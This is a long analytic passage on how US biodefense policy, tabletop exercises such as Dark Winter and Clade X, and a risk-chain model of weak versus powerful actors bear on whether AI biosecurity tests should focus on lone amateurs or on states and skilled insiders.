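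In the early 1990s, officials in Washington treated terrorism as a second- or third-tier problem and expected terrorists to use bombs and guns. Brian Jenkins of RAND summed up the prevailing view when he said that terrorists wanted "a lot of people watching, not a lot of people dead". Those who disagreed included Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel Prize-winning geneticist who advised the Pentagon, and Frank Young, who ran emergency preparedness at the Public Health Service. Richard Danzig, then a senior Navy official and later the leader of the Aum study, also disagreed, as did Richard Clarke of the National Security Council staff.

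This group gained an audience in 1995. Aum carried out its subway attack in March, and antigovernment extremists bombed a federal building in Oklahoma City in April. In May, Larry Wayne Harris, a member of a neo-Nazi organization, obtained plague bacteria under false pretenses. The cases were unrelated, but the White House came to believe that terrorists of every kind were growing interested in chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. A secret presidential directive followed in June. Clarke, whose staff drafted it, added a clause that gave the highest priority to stopping terrorists from using such weapons. He later recalled that nobody objected, though some people found the wording odd.

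Senator Sam Nunn, whose subcommittee held hearings on Aum, asked his staff how well the government could cope with an attack of this kind, but not how likely one was. In their March 1996 report, the staff asserted that the question was when an attack would happen, not if. Milton Leitenberg, an arms control specialist at the University of Maryland, had told the hearings that Aum failed with biology despite almost unlimited money. He considered states the more important threat, because terrorists were more likely to take up biological weapons if more governments developed them, and he asked for a system to verify compliance with the BWC. Leitenberg had made most of the case against focusing on terrorists thirty years before Hersman and Nelson made theirs about AI.

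Spending on "domestic preparedness" was small at first. Congress authorized $42.6 million for it in fiscal 1997, out of about $6.7 billion for all measures against terrorism. A year later the General Accounting Office, which audits federal spending, found that more than forty agencies were involved and that nobody had based the spending on a sound assessment of the threat.

The larger increase followed a meeting in April 1998 between Clinton and seven outside experts. Clarke had chosen them with advice from Lederberg, Young and the geneticist Craig Venter, who all took part. Clinton had been reading *The Cobra Event*, a thriller about a biological attack on New York, and asked whether such fears were plausible. The experts said they were. Only Barbara Rosenberg, a biologist who campaigned for inspections under the BWC, drew attention to the treaty. The group then proposed almost $2 billion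 over five years for civilian biodefense, and in June Clinton asked Congress to add about $300 million to the 1999 budget for defense against chemical and biological terrorism. The next year he asked for $1.4 billion, according to Russo's *Bioterrorism Concerns Heightened*. These figures cover different things, and some are requests rather than spending, but they show that the budget was growing quickly before the 2001 letters.

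Wright adds that all seven except Rosenberg would eventually benefit from biodefense contracts through biotechnology companies. This is a reason to treat their advice with caution, but it doesn't show that they were insincere. Lederberg, for example, had worried for decades about small nations and insurgent groups getting germ weapons. Wright's evidence about how the government reached its view is more damaging. Officials relied on advisers who mostly agreed with one another, and they studied the country's vulnerability much more closely than the intentions or abilities of possible attackers. However, a threat can be real even if officials have assessed it badly, and Wright set out to explain how the policy arose rather than to judge it in full.

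### The officials' case and the 2008 forecast

Officials had their own reasons for focusing on terrorists. Clarke (1999), in *Finding the right balance against bioterrorism*, explained that the government had been looking at how nations or terrorist groups might attack the United States without fighting its military directly. Iraq had used chemical weapons and appeared to be hiding a biological program, and Aum then carried out its attacks. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Bad Medicine for Biological Terror* (2000), Defense Secretary William Cohen said an attack was a matter of when, not if, and Clinton admitted that the thought of one kept him awake at night.

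Little in the historical record supported them. Wright cites a study of 269 claims worldwide about the use of biological agents in the twentieth century. It substantiated only 27 cases in which a terrorist organization had even shown an interest in them. Five of these involved use or attempted use, and only one harmed anyone. In that case, a religious cult in Oregon made people ill by contaminating salad bars, but nobody died. Ackerman, Kallenborn and Bleek, in CTC Sentinel's *The Biological Threat* (2022), likewise found only 38 biological cases among more than 200,000 terrorist events between 1970 and 2019.

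At a symposium that Russo covered, Lederberg answered that terrorists had rarely used biological weapons because of their experience and motives, and that both were changing. He also argued that attacks and natural epidemics called for the same measures, such as disease surveillance and new drugs, so the money would do some good even if no terrorist ever struck. This second argument is better because it doesn't depend on a forecast, but it supports spending on public health in general and is no reason to organize that spending around terrorists.

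The best-known official forecast came in December 2008 from a commission that Congress had created to study the spread of weapons of mass destruction and their use by terrorists. Its report, *World at Risk*, judged that a terrorist attack with such a weapon was more likely than not by the end of 2013. The commission also thought terrorists were more likely to obtain and use a biological weapon than a nuclear one (D'Agostino and Martin, 2009, *The bioscience revolution & the biological weapons threat*).

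No terrorist caused mass casualties with a biological or nuclear weapon by the end of 2013, and none has done so since. One miss proves little about a forecast of this kind, because an event with a 55 percent chance fails to happen 45 percent of the time. The longer record is more informative. Suppose that the commission meant an even chance in every five-year period, which is the mildest reading of its words. The chance of getting from December 2008 to October 2026, nearly 18 years, without an attack would then be

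0.5^(17.8/5) ≈ 8 percent

Either the world has been lucky or the commission's estimate was too high. Defenders of the commission could reply that its warning led governments to take precautions, or that the definition of a weapon of mass destruction is loose. Prosecutors had planned to charge Ivins with using one, for example, although his alleged attack killed only five people. Islamic State later used chlorine and weak mustard gas in Iraq and Syria, but those attacks began after the commission's deadline and were far smaller than the catastrophe officials had been describing since 1995.

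The commission advised the government to worry more about biologists becoming terrorists than about terrorists learning biology. Its report appeared four months after the FBI publicly named Ivins, and this advice fits his case better than it fits the lone novice of later debates.

### From al-Qaeda to the lone amateur

In the years after 9/11, officials mostly feared al-Qaeda, an organized group with money, recruits and, they believed, a government behind it. Bergen describes their alarm when the CIA learned that Osama bin Laden had met a Pakistani nuclear scientist before the attacks. They also believed that Saddam Hussein might give al-Qaeda weapons, which became part of the case for invading Iraq in 2003. AI company tests instead model an untrained individual, which is evidence against the idea that the companies inherited their threat model from homeland security after 2001.

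The idea that Iraq might work through terrorists was also years old. In the 1990s Danzig had suggested that Saddam might use them to attack with biological weapons while distancing himself from the attack. In November 1997 TIME reported that officials were worried about "strategic crime", in which a government's weapons would pass to semi-independent terrorists, according to the Washington Examiner. After American forces found an unfinished laboratory near Kandahar, Brookings' *Chemical and Biological Weapons* noted that US intelligence officials reportedly believed al-Qaeda would need help from foreign experts or a government to mount an effective program. That belief would rule out a novice mounting one alone.

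Individuals had a minor place in the policy of the period, which did not treat the untrained loner as the standard attacker. Harris acted alone when he obtained his plague bacteria, and his case led Congress to tighten controls on dangerous organisms in 1996. The villain of *The Cobra Event* is a rogue scientist. *The vital importance of a web of prevention* explains that UN Security Council Resolution 1540, passed in 2004, requires every government to keep biological weapons away from non-state actors, which it defines to include any individual acting without a state's authority. In a speech that February, Bush warned of "small groups of fanatics, or failing states" armed with a single vial.

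The amateur seems to have become prominent by another route, through synthetic biology. Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris (2014), in *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, traced the idea of the amateur threat partly to the field's founders. While seeking political and financial support, Drew Endy, one of the field's leading figures, stressed that it would probably be impossible to control who had the tools to manipulate living things. Rob Carlson, another early advocate, wrote in a biosecurity journal that the spread of skills was inevitable. Both presented this as a danger as well as a promise. By 2009 the European Commission's ethics advisers were warning of "garage terrorism", and two political scientists described synthetic biology as a well-funded effort to eliminate the need for tacit knowledge.

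Jefferson and colleagues responded with studies of undergraduate teams in an annual synthetic biology competition. The students had experienced supervisors and proper laboratories but still went through many rounds of failed experiments. One student who had hoped to learn laboratory work gave up after a few weeks because the project left too little time to master the basics.

The lone amateur was therefore a familiar figure by about 2009, eight years after the letters and well before chatbots. Homeland security probably helped spread the idea, since it had created an audience, with budgets and journals, that was already looking for non-state attackers. But the central assumption in tests of novices, that technology can replace training, comes more from claims about biology than from anything officials learned from al-Qaeda or Ivins. The historical version of the bias charge is strongest as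 a claim that governments after 1995 taught people to think of terrorists first, and much weaker as an explanation of why the terrorist in company tests has no training or organization.

Not all counterterrorism specialists had settled on that figure either. In the May 2022 issue of CTC Sentinel, published six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Ackerman, Kallenborn and Bleek used separate categories for lone actors, small cells, formal organizations, state-sponsored groups, and scientists who misuse their access. In the same issue, the security scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin wrote that the most significant new risks came largely from insiders, proxies of hostile states and people who experimented irresponsibly.

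## Who attacks in biodefense exercises, from Dark Winter to Clade X

Dark Winter and Clade X were tabletop exercises in which current and former officials responded to fictional biological attacks. Neither featured a lone amateur. In Dark Winter, held in June 2001, former senator Sam Nunn played a president facing a smallpox outbreak, with Iraq as the main suspect. In Clade X, held in Washington in May 2018, a similar group faced a virus engineered by a fictional doomsday movement.

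### How a tabletop exercise works

In a tabletop exercise, people hear about an emergency in installments and discuss what they would do at each point, instead of acting it out. Slides from CISA (2020), the US agency that protects critical infrastructure, define players as staff who discuss or perform their regular duties during the exercise. In exercises about national decisions, former officials often play the cabinet. Planners write the scenario, facilitators run it and evaluators watch. Some of the material is reserved for these three groups, as in CISA's *Healthcare and Public Health Suspicious Package Tabletop Exercise* (2023), a template that organizations fill in for themselves.

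Many of these exercises are local and practical. Dausey, Buehler and Lurie (2007), in *Designing and conducting tabletop exercises to assess public health preparedness*, drew lessons from 31 exercises they had run with state and local health departments. The organizers of Dark Winter and Clade X wanted to teach senior leaders and the public what a severe epidemic would demand of a government, and were less interested in testing any one agency's procedures.

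Before play begins, the designers decide what they want the players to learn, how fast the disease spreads, how much vaccine exists, what caused the outbreak, and which clues to release and when. The cause largely determines which players have work to do. If a foreign government is responsible, the secretary of defense has to think about retaliation. If the cause was a laboratory accident, the FBI may have nobody to arrest, and the health secretary may have to defend research that her department paid for.

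Some exercises have no attacker. Event 201, held in New York in October 2019, simulated a new coronavirus that passed from livestock to farmers in Brazil and killed 65 million people in eighteen months, according to Stern's *What The Pandemic Simulations Missed*. The table compares Event 201 with the two exercises that named or hinted at an attacker.

| | Dark Winter, 2001 | Clade X, 2018 | Event 201, 2019 |
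|---|---|---|---|
| Organizer | A Johns Hopkins biodefense center and three partners | Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security | The same center, with partners |
| Cause of the outbreak | Smallpox attacks in three states | Release of an engineered virus | Natural spread from animals |
| Attacker | Probably a state, or terrorists with a state behind them | A fictional doomsday group | None |
| Source of the capability | Probably former Soviet scientists | Designers judged it plausible and withheld the method | Not applicable |
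| Players | Current and former officials | Mostly former officials | Officials, business leaders and academics |
| Main concern | Too little vaccine | Faster vaccines and drugs | A pandemic with no human culprit |

Atlantic Storm, a 2005 exercise, was another smallpox scenario. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security lists a document on the discovery of a bioweapons laboratory among the exercise's materials. Lentzos and colleagues cite Dark Winter and a 2021 exercise about a genetically engineered mpox virus as evidence that experts and policymakers often rehearse the worst case, although biological weapons range from crude poisons sent by mail to engineered pandemics.

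### Dark Winter

The players met at Andrews Air Force Base and acted as the National Security Council in meetings set on three dates in December 2002. Besides Nunn, they included Governor Frank Keating of Oklahoma, who played himself. They watched briefings and news clips together, but the organizers also gave individual players memos suited to their posts, so the evidence about the attacker was divided among them. The script, *Dark Winter* (Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense, 2001), contains all the briefings and memos.

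The clues suggested a foreign attacker from the beginning. Before play started, a briefer described Iraqi troops near the Kuwaiti border, former Soviet weapons scientists working in Iraq and Iran, and the arrest of an al-Qaeda operative who had been trying to buy Soviet pathogens. At the first meeting, on 9 December, players learned of 20 confirmed smallpox cases in Oklahoma City. Nobody had claimed responsibility, and the FBI had no credible leads. In his opening remarks, Nunn said it was reasonable to assume that the outbreak was connected to the possible deployment of US troops to the Gulf, but that it might not be.

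That evening, a slide on the origin of the outbreak still listed accidental as well as intentional release, and the secretary of state learned that China blamed the United States and had raised the question of a laboratory accident. By the second meeting, on 15 December, the briefers were treating the outbreak as an attack.

With 300 people dead, the FBI's weapons unit told the attorney general and the FBI director that a state or a state-sponsored international terrorist organization was very probably responsible. It put the probability that a domestic group or an individual had acted without a state's help at "virtually zero", and thought former Soviet scientists had probably helped. The CIA director received intelligence that seemed to clear China, along with satellite images of deserted villages around a suspected Iraqi laboratory. Meanwhile, Nunn told everyone at the table that there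 was no forensic evidence against anyone.

On 22 December, with 16,000 cases and 1,000 deaths, the directors of the CIA and FBI learned that an Iraqi defector had claimed Iraq arranged the attacks through intermediaries. Analysts considered the claim "highly credible", though no forensic evidence supported it. Half an hour before the exercise ended, everyone saw copies of anonymous letters to three newspapers. The writers demanded that US forces leave Saudi Arabia and the Persian Gulf within a week and threatened further attacks. The letters included a genetic fingerprint that matched the outbreak. The players finished the exercise strongly suspecting Iraq but without proof.

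The script includes what the players were given but not what they said or decided, so it cannot show whether the suspicion changed any decision. But the designers clearly wanted it to matter. They asked the players how certain the government had to be before it blamed anyone, and what retribution would be appropriate. In an invented opinion poll, 48 percent of Americans wanted the president to consider nuclear weapons against any nation proven responsible. Every vaccine plan offered at the first meeting reserved 2.5 million of the country's 12 million doses for the military, which might have been about to fight in the Gulf. Keeping those doses from civilians would have been much harder to justify if the suspect had been a domestic cult and there had been no crisis abroad.

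The designers were less consistent about how the attackers had carried out the attack. On the first evening, a health official told everyone that a person who already had the virus would face no major technical problems. A more cautious memo to the CIA and FBI directors said that a well-funded terrorist organization could do it with both the virus and a scientist from the Soviet program. Six days later, the FBI's weapons unit judged the work far beyond the ability of any known terrorist group, domestic or international, without a government's help.

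These are three different threat models. The last is closest to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's view that knowledge is the main barrier. The organizers gave only the easiest version to the whole room.

### Clade X

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Clade X* page describes a day of simulated National Security Council meetings, held in a Washington hotel on 15 May 2018. Nearly 150 invited guests watched in person, and anyone could watch online. Ten people played the country's leaders. A former general counsel of the CIA played its director, and a former director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) played the CDC director.

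Players in the Clade X exercise first faced an unexplained respiratory illness. Global Health NOW's *Clade X* (2018) recounts that Germany moved quickly to isolate the sick and trace their contacts, while Venezuela denied that it had an outbreak. Scientists then identified a new virus with no vaccine or drug. Indiana Public Media's *The Lessons Of A Pandemic Simulation* (2019) reports that the players later discovered that a group had engineered the virus to reduce the world's population to pre-industrial levels.

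The designers named the fictional group A Brighter Dawn. *Clade X Background* (2022), from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, describes it as an American organization from the 1990s that wanted to reverse the damage overpopulation was doing to the planet. Its early activities were peaceful and included lectures and discussions. The designers modeled it partly on Aum Shinrikyo, which they described as a cult that "developed and used chemical and biological weapons".

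That description is accurate, but Aum's biological attacks apparently harmed nobody. The designers took Aum's apocalyptic beliefs and organization and added the scientific success Aum never had. That success needs more explanation than anything else in the scenario, but outsiders had to take it largely on trust. Eric Toner, who led the exercise team, told Business Insider that researchers were convinced such a virus could be created and released, but he would not reveal exactly how they had determined this, because "we don't want to provide a recipe".

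Toner was right to keep the method private, but this means a skeptic cannot check the judgment on which the plot depends. The designers could have published, without revealing the method, how many specialists they consulted, how many of them disagreed, and how many trained people and years of work they had assumed. Those details would let a reader compare A Brighter Dawn with Aum or with the Soviet program. A group with fifty virologists and ten years would be a very different threat from one with three graduate students, even if both ended up with the same virus.

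Clade X ended in catastrophe, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Clade X pandemic exercise highlights policies needed* (2018). The Washington Post's headline gave the death toll as 150 million. The organizers recommended six policy goals. The first, in the Center's *Implications of Clade X for National Policy* (2022), was to be able to produce vaccines and drugs for new diseases within months instead of years. That ability would be just as useful against a natural pandemic, so the recommendation did not depend on A Brighter Dawn being the attacker.

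### Why designers might prefer a non-state group

Making the attacker a small group with no state backing keeps an exercise focused on the epidemic. In Dark Winter, the players had to consider troop deployments, allies, oil and possible war with Iraq as well as smallpox. That is realistic, but it leaves less time to discuss hospitals. The Clade X organizers wanted to identify long-term policies against pandemics, and a foreign war would have distracted from that goal.

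Making the attacker a non-state group also lets designers avoid accusing a real government. Dark Winter's designers named Iraq, but the United States was already in open conflict with it. Clade X was livestreamed publicly, and three months later its organizers presented it at a meeting of the Biological Weapons Convention. A scenario with Russia or China as the attacker would probably have started an argument there about that choice.

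The choice of disease better explains why exercises feature apocalyptic sects, and it accounts for much of what critics attribute to a bias about actors. A government could not stop a pandemic virus from coming back to harm its own population, which makes the virus a poor weapon for a state. This is no drawback for a group that wants fewer people everywhere. A designer who starts with a pandemic and then looks for a deliberate attacker will therefore tend to choose an apocalyptic sect, even without believing that sects are more dangerous than states in general.

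But none of this requires a terrorist group. Designers can make the attacker a fictional country, leave the culprit unknown, or use a natural outbreak, as Event 201 did. They probably keep an attacker because it gives the attorney general and the CIA director a role, and because an attack interests security officials who might leave a natural epidemic to the health department.

People who train only against stateless groups also get no practice with the questions that a state attack would raise, such as how much proof to demand before retaliating and whether to share the evidence with allies. Dark Winter's players faced those questions in 2001. In this respect the older exercise covered more of what Hersman and Nelson now want governments to examine.

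### When a scenario becomes evidence

A biodefense exercise, like a fire drill, doesn't have to explain how the emergency started or show that one is likely, as long as its audience uses it to judge the response. In the formula for expected harm, the designers set a, the chance of an attempt, and s, the chance that it succeeds, to 1 by writing a successful attack into the script. A designer who thinks such an attack has a one in two chance of success could write exactly the same scenario as one who puts the chance at one in a million. The remaining term, h, is the harm from a successful attack, and it also depends on the designers' assumptions about the disease.

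The organizers of Clade X were fairly open about what they had invented. Their page carries a notice that the scenario and the inputs experts used to model its impact were fictional. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Clade X Exercise* (2022) describes a mixture of past events and "well-researched fictional elements". Some of the coverage was less careful. Global Health NOW told readers that the pandemic was a mock one, then called the storyline "all too plausible". Business Insider described Aum's failed biological program and then claimed that synthetic biology had made deadly weapons far simpler to produce. Its account uses the fictional group's success and this claim about the real world to support each other, though neither is evidence for the other.

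Seventeen years after the exercise, Business Insider also described Dark Winter as a scenario in which a terrorist group released smallpox. The article left out the government that the FBI's weapons unit had thought almost certainly responsible. One article can't establish how common this version was, but it shows how a retelling can narrow a threat model.

Assumptions about how fast a disease spreads can harden in the same way. In the last meeting of Dark Winter, players saw a chart on which total smallpox cases rose from 3,000 to 3 million over three further rounds of infection, with a million deaths. Each round multiplied the total by ten:

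3,000 × 10³ = 3,000,000

The projection depends heavily on the assumption that each case infects ten others. With a multiplier of five, the same calculation gives 375,000 cases, and with three it gives 81,000. The slides from the first evening gave an even higher historical figure of 13 to 20 infections per case. But according to a separate briefing that evening, spread usually required close contact, and isolation and vaccination could prevent it. By the time the players saw the projection, schools had closed across the country and nonessential travel was restricted. A constant multiplier of ten does not allow for these measures to work better as people grow more frightened and more careful.

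The briefer's notes call the numbers "highly speculative". This matters because the exercise's main finding, that the United States had far too little vaccine, depends largely on how fast the epidemic spread. Under the most sparing plan, 8.9 million of the 12 million doses would have remained after the first round of vaccination, and a slower outbreak might have stayed within that supply. Buying more would still have been sensible, since a government wants enough for a bad case as well as the likely one. But Dark Winter doesn't prove that smallpox would overwhelm the country, because the result depends on a multiplier that the designers chose.

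### Attackers in a small sample

Of the three exercises in the table, one pointed to a state, probably acting through intermediaries, one used an organized group, and one had no attacker. None made a lone actor or a current insider the culprit, although the Soviet veterans in Dark Winter were former insiders of a state program.

Three cases are far too few to reveal what designers usually do. According to Stern, organizers ran dozens of pandemic exercises in the two decades before COVID-19. Suppose that 63 percent of them had featured a lone attacker. The chance of picking three at random and finding no lone attacker among them would still be

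0.37³ ≈ 5 percent

The sample therefore can't rule out that lone attackers were common in other exercises. It also isn't random, because the same institution helped run all three exercises and several people took part in more than one. Thomas Inglesby, Randy Larsen and Tara O'Toole briefed the players in Dark Winter and worked on Clade X or played in it. Margaret Hamburg played the health secretary in both. At best, the sample is evidence about one influential circle, whose two best-known attack scenarios assumed much more organization and expertise than an amateur with a chatbot has.

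The overlap also supports part of the historical claim about bias. Jim Talent, who played the defense secretary in Clade X, had been vice chairman of the commission that forecast a terrorist attack with a weapon of mass destruction by the end of 2013. Jamie Gorelick, who played the attorney general, had served on the 9/11 Commission. Tom Daschle, who played the Senate majority leader and had once held that post, had been sent one of the anthrax letters. People and concerns from the years around 2001 thus carried over into the pandemic exercises of 2018. The overlap does not show whether they then carried over into AI policy.

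### Influence on officials and on AI scenarios

Nunn took Dark Winter to Congress within a month. On 23 July 2001 he told a House hearing on biological attacks that the country's lack of preparation was "a real emergency" (his testimony is on the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Dark Winter* page). His subcommittee had held hearings on Aum in the 1990s, so he already took the threat seriously, but the exercise gave him a vivid example.

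Any effect Dark Winter had on spending is hard to isolate, because the anthrax letters arrived in autumn 2001. CIDRAP's *In simulated smallpox attack, vaccine shortage crippled national response* (2002) reported that the organizers' analysis came out in a medical journal in April 2002. By then, the letters had already made Washington worry about bioterrorism. The plan for a larger smallpox vaccine stockpile cannot have come from the exercise, because the script already mentions a CDC contract for 40 million new doses. In remarks quoted in KFF's *Outbreak Simulation Highlights Strengths, Weaknesses Of U.S., Global Pandemic Response*, Inglesby later said there had been enormous progress in preparedness since 2001, including stockpiles and new federal offices, but he did not credit the exercises.

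*Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security*, an entry in LittleSis, a database of powerful people and institutions, makes a stronger claim. It credits Dark Winter with helping to spur President Bush to adopt Directive 51, a largely classified plan to keep the government running in a catastrophe. The entry gives no evidence for this, such as a memoir or a White House document.

Dark Winter and the later case for invading Iraq both involved a hidden Iraqi weapons program and attacks through terrorists. That fear dated from the 1990s, and the exercise's designers and the Bush administration could both have drawn on it, so the resemblance doesn't show that one influenced the other.

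The record of who heard about Clade X is clear. Its organizers briefed congressional staff in July 2018 and the CDC in September. They also ran a shortened version for congressional staff with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington foundation, and other groups. According to NTI's *Risky Business*, the purpose was to demonstrate the need for continued support against infectious disease. CSIS's *Clade X Pandemic Simulation Exercise* describes a later run at a think tank, in which members of Congress played. These events are evidence that the exercise received attention. Demonstrating influence would require finding a budget or law whose drafters relied on the exercise, and ruling out that they would have acted anyway.

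The links to AI are weaker. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has also been a major funder of AI safety work, paid for Clade X. BlueDot Impact trains people for careers in AI safety as well as biosecurity, and *Unit 7* of its pandemics course lists a guide to Clade X. People who go on to work on AI could learn the scenario there. Neither link shows that anyone copied the attacker into an AI test.

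The content of the scenarios is some evidence that the designers of AI tests did not copy them directly. Clade X has the virus and the terrorists that Hersman and Nelson complain about, but its terrorists are A Brighter Dawn, an organization with a history and a shared ideology. Dark Winter's investigators all but ruled out an individual acting alone. If the designers did borrow from these exercises, they kept the disease and replaced the attacker. Their reason for replacing the attacker must have come from somewhere else, such as the claims about amateurs in synthetic biology or the companies' interest in what a chatbot adds.

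## A model of many weak actors and few powerful ones

An analyst can also come to focus on the lone amateur through simple arithmetic. Far more people have a little skill than run a government weapons program, and many small chances can add up to more danger than a few large ones. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More: Biohackers, Disgruntled Postdocs, or Bad Governments?*, used a mathematical model to work out when this happens. Cassidy Nelson, who had therefore already studied when a focus on amateurs makes sense, later co-wrote the TIME article criticizing the focus on the "lone wolf virus terrorist".

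### The risk chain

In the model, an attack is a chain of steps from an actor's intent to a biological event. Failure at any step ends the attempt. Each actor has a level of power, a single number representing both resources and ability.

The chance of passing a step rises with power along an S-shaped, or sigmoid, curve. Near the bottom of the curve an actor almost always fails, and a little more money or training makes hardly any difference. In the middle the chance climbs steeply. Near the top the actor almost always succeeds, so extra power again adds little. The most common curve of this shape is the logistic:

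p(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − d)))

Here p(x) is the chance that an actor with power x passes the step. The step's difficulty, d, is the power at which an actor has an even chance of passing, and k sets the steepness of the curve.

Power itself follows a power law, the pattern that gives a country a few enormous cities and a great many small towns. The number of actors with power of at least x is proportional to

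x^(−α)

where α sets how quickly the numbers thin out. If α is 1, actors with a thousand times the power are a thousand times as rare.

Sandberg and Nelson also assume that the steps are independent, so that passing one does not change the chance of passing the next. If m steps are equally hard, an actor's chance of completing them all is p(x)^m, and N actors of equal power who each try once can expect

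N × p(x)^m

successes. In the earlier formula for expected harm, p(x)^m is s, the chance that an attempt succeeds. (Sandberg and Nelson write N for the number of steps, but here N still means the number of actors.)

*Who Should We Fear More* concludes that if a biological event occurred, a powerful actor would probably be responsible, even though weak actors are far more numerous. As the number of steps falls, however, weak actors can quickly overtake powerful ones as the likely source. Because this result ranks the likely sources of an event without estimating how likely the event is, a change that made every actor more dangerous could leave the ranking the same.

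### An example with invented numbers

Suppose there are 10,000 weak actors, each with a 0.1 chance of passing any step, and ten strong ones, each with a 0.9 chance. Each actor tries once. The table shows the expected number of successes.

| Case | 10,000 weak actors | 10 strong actors |
|---|---|---|
| Five steps | 0.1 | 5.9 |
| Three steps | 10 | 7.3 |
| Two steps | 100 | 8.1 |
| Five steps, AI raises the weak to 0.3 on all five | 24.3 | 5.9 |
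| Five steps, AI raises the weak to 0.3 on four | 8.1 | 5.9 |
| Five steps, AI raises the weak to 0.3 on three | 2.7 | 5.9 |

With five steps, the strong actors account for about 98 percent of the expected successes. Removing a step multiplies the weak actors' expected successes by ten but the strong actors' by only about 1.1, because the strong actors would almost certainly have passed that step anyway. Once only three steps remain, the weak actors account for most of the expected successes.

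AI could shorten the chain by doing a step for the user, or it could make the steps easier. If the weak actors' chance of success rose from 0.1 to 0.3 on all five steps, they would still fail at most steps, but their total would grow by a factor of 3⁵, or 243, and far exceed the strong actors' total. Raising the chance to about 0.23 on every step would make the two totals equal. A company that finds that AI gives modest help across the whole chain therefore has a good reason to concentrate on novices.

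If the same help reaches only three of the five steps, the weak actors manage 2.7 successes, still fewer than the powerful ones. If AI made only one step certain, they would manage just 1 success. So a critic can accept that chatbots make novices much better at some parts of the work and still argue that states are the greater danger.

The critic's position is weaker if the question is what AI adds. On a logistic curve, a fixed increase in power multiplies the odds of success by a fixed factor, so the increase that takes a weak actor's chance of success on a step from 0.1 to 0.3 takes a strong actor's from 0.9 only to about 0.97. If both groups use the same AI and get this help on three steps, expected successes rise from 5.9 to 7.4 among the strong and from 0.1 to 2.7 among the weak. AI has then added 1.5 expected successes among the strong and 2.6 among the weak, so in this case added risk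 is a reason to worry about the weak, even though the strong still account for most of the total risk.

### Who belongs in the pool

The argument from numbers predates chatbots. The philosopher Toby Ord made it in an interview with 80,000 Hours, saying that as biotechnology spreads, the pool of people who could include someone with "omnicidal tendencies" grows "thousands or millions of times larger". *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, a post in a series that disputes high estimates of such dangers, opens by quoting the interview. In the example, the weak actors together would match the powerful ones over five steps, without any help from AI, if their number grew 59-fold to about 590,000.

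But this assumes that the newcomers are as capable as the people already in the pool. When a technology spreads, those who join late are likely to be less skilled. If a million newcomers each had a 0.05 chance of completing each of five steps, they would add only about 0.3 successes, because halving the chance per step cuts the chance of completing all five by a factor of 32. A larger pool matters most if something also raises its members' ability, as AI might.

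Jefferson and colleagues' doubts about amateur biologists apply to the original pool as well as to the newcomers. But their evidence predates modern AI, so it is relevant to the size of the pool in 2014 and is little help in judging how an AI assistant might change it.

The chain also starts with intent, so the 10,000 in the example must be people who would attack. Many more people could attack, and nobody knows what fraction of them would want to. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, called the need to assess and model intent a key issue with deliberate misuse. *Going Viral*, an article from West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, treats threat as a combination of intent and capability, and draws on a database that listed 107 bioterrorist incidents as of its last update in 2017. The database would miss attempts that failed in secret, but its count is still far below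 10,000.

Intent can reverse the ranking. With two steps, the weak actors have 100 expected successes and the powerful ones have 8.1. If only one in a hundred weak actors would ever try, their total falls to 1 and the powerful actors are ahead again.

Deterrence can put weak actors back in the lead. With five steps, the model gives 5.9 expected successes for strong actors and 0.1 for weak ones. If fear of retaliation cut each strong actor's chance of attacking to one in a hundred, the strong actors' total would fall to 0.06, below that of weak actors who had nothing to lose. Defenders of the novice focus who think governments will not use these weapons are relying on this low chance of attack, although they often talk as if the argument were about skill.

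### Harm and steps that go together

Counting successful attacks gives a poisoned meal the same weight as a pandemic. The calculation in the National Academies' *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* accounts for harm by multiplying the probability that someone will use each biological agent by the expected consequences, then adding up the results. But the results are added up by biological agent, not by attacker, so the total by itself does not show whether the danger comes from a lone individual or a government.

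If a successful attack by a strong actor killed a hundred times as many people as one by a weak actor, strong actors would still cause more expected harm when an attack takes only two steps. Measured in units of the harm from one weak actor's attack, the totals would be 810 for strong actors and 100 for weak ones. The largest attacks may well account for most of the expected deaths. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* cites earlier studies of biological and chemical terrorism in which an attack that killed ten times as many people was about a third as likely, so it would contribute about three times as much expected harm. But those studies rest mostly on small attacks, and the paper calls its own extension of the pattern to billions of deaths "naive".

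A successful attack by a state may do less harm than one by a weaker actor, because armies prefer weapons they can control. In the five-step case without AI, the weak actors would cause as much total harm as the strong ones if each of their successes did 59 times as much harm as a strong actor's.

Helping strong actors also affects the ranking mainly through harm. Ten strong actors who try once each can't have more than ten successes, so AI can't raise their count to the 24.3 successes expected from weak actors with AI help on all five steps. But if AI raised strong actors' chance of success to 0.97 on every step, they would expect 8.6 successes, and if it also tripled the harm from each success, their total expected harm would again exceed that of the weak actors. A company that tests only whether its model makes an attack more likely to work would miss this increase in harm per success.

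The assumption that the steps are independent may affect the result most. A person who is good at one kind of laboratory work is probably good at others, and a careless person is careless throughout. Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 weak actors are talented, with a 0.9 chance of success at every step, and the other 9,900 have a chance of about 0.09. The average is still 0.1. But over five steps, the group's expected number of successes rises from 0.1 to 59, ten times as many as for the strong actors, and almost all of them come from the talented 100.

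These hundred people look more like the disgruntled postdocs of the paper's title than like novices. They would not be visible in an average over a large population, or in a trial that reports only its participants' average performance. Even a test that found no benefit for ordinary beginners would not show how many of these more skilled people there are or what AI does for them.

### One very hard step

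Steps may also differ in difficulty, in which case *Who Should We Fear More* finds that the hardest step is the main limit on who gets through. Suppose the example had a sixth step that a weak actor had a one in 100,000 chance of passing and a strong actor a one in ten chance. Even if AI made the weak actors certain to pass the other five steps, they would expect only 0.1 successes between them, while the strong actors would expect 0.6 without any AI.

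Michael Montague, who gave Olvera the low estimate of how many Americans could misuse a virus's genome, thinks such a step exists. In *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, he argues that anyone who designs a new organism to cause a global catastrophe has to establish whether it would spread in the outside world. He thinks this depends mostly on the environment and very little on the organism, so nobody can calculate the answer from the design. He estimates that this step is tens of thousands or even tens of millions of times as hard as the earlier ones. He argues that AI would not remove the difficulty, because more computing power cannot supply the missing real-world data.

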